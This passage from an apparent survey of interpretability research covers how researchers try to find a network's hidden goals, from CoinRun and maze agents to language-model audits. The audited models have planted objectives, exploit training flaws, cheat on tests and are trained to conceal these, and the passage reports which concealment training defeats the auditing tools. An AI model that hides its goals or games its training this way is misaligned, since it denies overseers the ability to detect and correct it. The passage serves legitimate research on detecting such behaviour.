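Researchers use the tools discussed so far to look for things they can already name, such as refusal or a hidden test failure. A network's goal is harder to find, because researchers may not know what it is and can't assume that it matches what training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated such a mismatch with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles but generally ran past the coin, because its goal was to reach the end of the level.

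Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether a path more likely came from a policy with some goal or from one with none. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

Watching the agent on its training levels can't reveal which goal it has. If R is a possible goal and τ is a recorded run, then

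p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R).

As long as the coin is always at the end, p(τ | R) is the same for "reach the coin" and "reach the end", so no number of runs changes their relative probability. Levels with a moved coin do distinguish them, but collecting the coin is weak evidence for "reach the coin", because an agent running to the end picks up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would get it 95% of the time and an agent that ignores coins 55%. Each missed coin then multiplies the odds of "reach the end" over "reach the coin" by nine, while each collected coin divides them by only 1.7.

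Changing the training levels changed the goal the agent learned, even though the reward stayed the same. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. So even a researcher who knew the training objective completely could not infer from it what the agent had learned to pursue.

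### Where each view says to look

If features are task-independent, a coin-seeking agent and an end-seeking agent both encode the coin and the end wall, and in much the same way. A probe that finds the coin would succeed on either agent, so its success is no evidence about the goal. The goal has to lie in how later layers turn features into actions. In the simplest case, the agent's tendency to move right is a weighted sum,

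s = w₁c + w₂m,

where c is 1 if the coin is to the right and m is 1 if the end wall is. During training c and m are always equal, so only the total w₁ + w₂ affects behaviour. An agent with weights (1, 0) seeks the coin and one with weights (0, 1) seeks the wall, although they have identical features and behave identically in training. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change c without changing m and see whether the action changes. Task-independence does make the goal easier to name, because a direction already labelled "coin" in one network can help to describe what the weights in another respond to.

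If features are task-relative, what a network groups together or separates is evidence about its objective. For example, Halvagal and colleagues could have guessed from the groupings alone which of their maze networks had learned values and which had learned actions. The groupings appeared before performance peaked, so this evidence may be available partway through training. But detectors have to be rebuilt for each kind of training. Both maze networks headed for the same place but grouped locations differently, so a detector calibrated on one would give wrong results on the other.

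Broad training also weakens the evidence, since adding just a second task made the geometry of Park's networks much less distinctive. Large language models are trained far more broadly, so their overall geometry probably contains little information about any one objective.

### The goal that a grouping leaves open

Even a clear grouping may fit several goals. In the 2×2 grid, a network that outputs state value can represent the two cells beside the goal identically. The table gives the state values for three possible goal locations.

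| Cell | Goal at top right | Goal at bottom left | Goal at bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher finds that a network has merged the top-left and bottom-right cells. The goal can't be in either of those cells, because the network would then have to separate them. But the problem is symmetric about the diagonal joining the other two cells, so the grouping fits a goal at the top right or bottom left equally well. If all four locations were equally likely beforehand, identifying the goal takes two bits of information, and the grouping provides one.

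The other bit is easy to get from the network's output. A single move from the bottom-right cell is enough, since the agent goes up for one goal and left for the other.

Less symmetric worlds would leave fewer candidate goal locations, but a related ambiguity remains in all of them. A network that scores each state by V and one that scores it by −V need exactly the same distinctions between states, even though they rank the states in opposite order. Similarly, a language model that separates true statements from false ones might use the distinction to inform people or to deceive them.

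### Editing a suspected goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and otherwise often headed for the corner. A simple model predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

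About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that appeared to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could often redirect the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer.

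These edits show that the network uses the cheese's location, but the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese also redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The channels represent where a possible target is, and something else in the network determines whether the mouse goes there, as the task-independent view would predict.

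The researchers also didn't find a simple way to both strengthen and weaken the network's pursuit of each goal. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

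Features that affect an agent's behaviour can still be misleading about its goal if the training levels don't distinguish between the candidate goals. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in a CoinRun agent, then edited its weights to blind it to particular hazards. Blinding it to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it failed because of them from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The blindness was incomplete, since the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were invisible.

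The coin feature is harder to interpret. At one point the agent's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% when a yellow-brown shape appeared next to a wall, which Hilton and colleagues explain as the agent mistaking the shape for a coin. This seems to suggest that the agent values coins, but Langosco and colleagues found no similar effect in their own agent. When they compared 950 images with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference to the agent's estimate of success, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The two teams used different versions of the game, so their agents may have differed. Even so, researchers need to test a feature that responds to coins beside walls on coins without walls before interpreting it as a goal.

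Hilton and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. For each number of levels, two researchers rated how interpretable the features were in two agents. These are the average ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues hypothesise that interpretable features arise when training is diverse at the corresponding level of abstraction. They consider this highly unproven, partly because the raters could sometimes guess how many game levels an agent had trained on. If they are right, diversity helps with goals only when it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. CoinRun's layouts varied, which gave the agent a reason to recognise objects, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent had no reason to prefer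 it to the end wall.

### Representations of value

Another approach is to look for the network's estimate of how well it is doing and see what raises it. Agents trained with PPO, such as those Langosco and colleagues studied, have a part called the *critic* that makes this estimate explicitly.

The critic can be a poor guide to the agent's goal. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see whether the agent would stay there. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. This behaviour fits a goal of moving right, but a researcher who relied on the critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall.

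Language models may also have representations of value. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces their ability to predict reward-related information to a small subset of neurons. It calls some of them "value neurons", which predict how promising the current state is, and others "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain cells that encode errors in predicted reward. The paper supports their role with interventions and uses the value neurons to predict the model's confidence. Such neurons could help an auditor find the situations that a model rates highly. But confidence in an answer is an estimate of the chance of success at a task, and it could be equally high for a harmful task and a helpful one. A value estimate may also not match what the model does, as with the CoinRun critic.

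### Plans and sub-goals

Plans are more specific than values, and they can be readable before the network acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square, linear probes predicted from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, the agent would push a box off it. The probes did much better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if the agent uses the time to improve its plan.

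Bush and colleagues then built levels that had a short and a long solution, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the long one. They did this 200 times for the agent's route and 200 times for a box's route. Adding the directions in the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's route and 80.6% for the box's, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size.

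An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed the plan but left the goal in place. A decoded route that ends at a target is good evidence that the agent is trying to get a box there, but the researchers knew which squares and pushes to look for because they knew the rules. An agent with an unfamiliar goal might plan in terms that nobody has built a probe for.

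Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, partly avoid this problem by having a language model describe its own next step. They had a 32-billion-parameter coding model write programs from 253 lists of steps, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They then identified 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, whose outputs encode the next step. When they added these outputs to the activations of a separate run, the model could describe the step in plain English. The descriptions matched what the model went on to write about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and at least 90% of the time by the next line's indentation. The same outputs triggered the same operation up to 96% of the time when inserted into a program in a different language.

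These heads are enough to guide the model, but they aren't necessary. The model could still program most steps when, among the upper-layer heads, only these 122 could read the relevant part of the prompt. Blocking only these 122 from reading it also did little harm, and performance dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. An auditor who removed one encoding of a harmful goal could therefore leave another intact.

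Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and computes what is left to do, instead of carrying a goal forward from one token to the next. This matters for hidden goals, because a goal that training has built into the weights may have no instructions to reread. Any capable model has to represent a goal in its prompt, just as it represents other facts about its situation. The researchers report that readouts from the same heads are also informative about a misaligned model's intentions, which suggests that the method isn't limited to goals in the prompt.

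In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a marked square on a grid. Nonlinear probes recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal's location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next action, so a probe for the goal should work best on activations from before the reasoning.

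When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This could mean that the agent had a second goal of collecting keys, or that it had learned from other text and games that keys are usually worth collecting. Behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so Arghal and colleagues recommend combining behavioural tests with probes, although their own probes don't settle the question either.

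### Auditing models with planted behaviours

The researchers in these experiments already had candidate goals in mind. In an auditing game, investigators have to find out what a model was trained to do. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had a language model audit 56 models instead.

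Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either a simpler or a more robust method. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

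With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most effective tool, in which a second language model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue, without using the audited model's internals. Tools that read or edit activations helped less. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the more robust training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone.

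Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped in particular cases. In one version of a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder added, because latents about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator never worked out what they implied. Part of the difficulty is therefore getting from a relevant feature to the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as the investigator, and a more capable one might do better.

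### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can make planted training much easier to identify. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

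They then translated δ into words and added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding δ made the model write baking instructions even when the prompt asked for a joke about a physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language model and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models fine-tuned from seven others. With at most five questions to the models, it identified at least the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 questions but no access to δ. The method worked even for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences.

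The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Replacing the activations along δ with those of the original model worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, it improved them in two of the three models tested.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, the investigator on average did no better than identify the general subject in any setting. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace in the same test. This is consistent with crosscoders finding chat-specific latents, because those latents respond to particular conversations, whereas δ captures only a constant shift on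 unrelated text.

### A shared direction for misalignment

A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine, an example of what researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions for misalignment, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. If this held generally, a detector built on one misaligned model might work on others.

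In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.001 heads would be expected to do so.

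| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned responses | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misalignment without making the responses less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads' outputs between copies, which recovered 59–119% of the heads' effect on which responses a copy preferred. The evidence is limited to nine prompts with 16 responses each. All three copies started from the same weights, which could lead them to reuse the same heads, so the result is weak evidence about models from different families.

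The shared direction depends heavily on the format of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from datasets written as advice or general chat with directions from datasets written as code. Some of the content appeared in both formats.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
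| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and chat about unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Using the wrong direction can do harm. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, the model became significantly more misaligned, whereas removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned.

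The misalignment was also less general than the name suggests. Li and colleagues scored the responses of 12 fine-tuned models to 822 prompts, and measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Some of this correlation may reflect the type of prompt, since open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data for the three advice datasets. But the distance is measured in the model before fine-tuning, so an auditor could use it to predict which prompts will get the most harmful responses after training on a given dataset.

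These results fit a mixture of the two views. Fine-tuning seems to build on representations the original model already had, so datasets produce similar changes unless they differ enough. A misalignment detector is therefore most trustworthy on models whose training resembled that of the models it was built on, and an auditor may not know whether a given model's training did.

### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

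Nearly all the evidence about finding hidden objectives in language models comes from objectives that researchers planted, which are probably easier to find. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace that ordinary training doesn't. The auditor also has a copy of the model from just before the objective was planted, whereas a goal that develops gradually over a long training run leaves no obvious earlier copy to compare with. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a concerning behaviour emerges more diffusely.

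Planted behaviours can be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because researchers train the models to hide them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, for the same planted behaviours. A model that acquires a goal by accident may have no tendency to conceal it, and the goal could be obvious from ordinary use. The difficult case would be a capable model that develops both the goal and the concealment without anyone intending either. Finding planted goals is only weak evidence that auditors would succeed in that case. Failing to find them is more worrying, because the auditors had advantages they would lack there.

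The maze and CoinRun agents are the best examples here of goals that nobody planted. Researchers discovered those goals by moving the cheese or the coin and observing the agents, and only then looked for them inside the network. They also worked with small networks in simple worlds, where they could list the plausible goals in advance. In a fairer test for language models, researchers would follow the same design by training a model on a broad range of tasks in which the rewarded outcome always coincides with another outcome, then separating the two to see which one the model pursues. Auditors would get the model but not the cases where the outcomes differ, and would have to identify the goal from the model's internals and its behaviour elsewhere.
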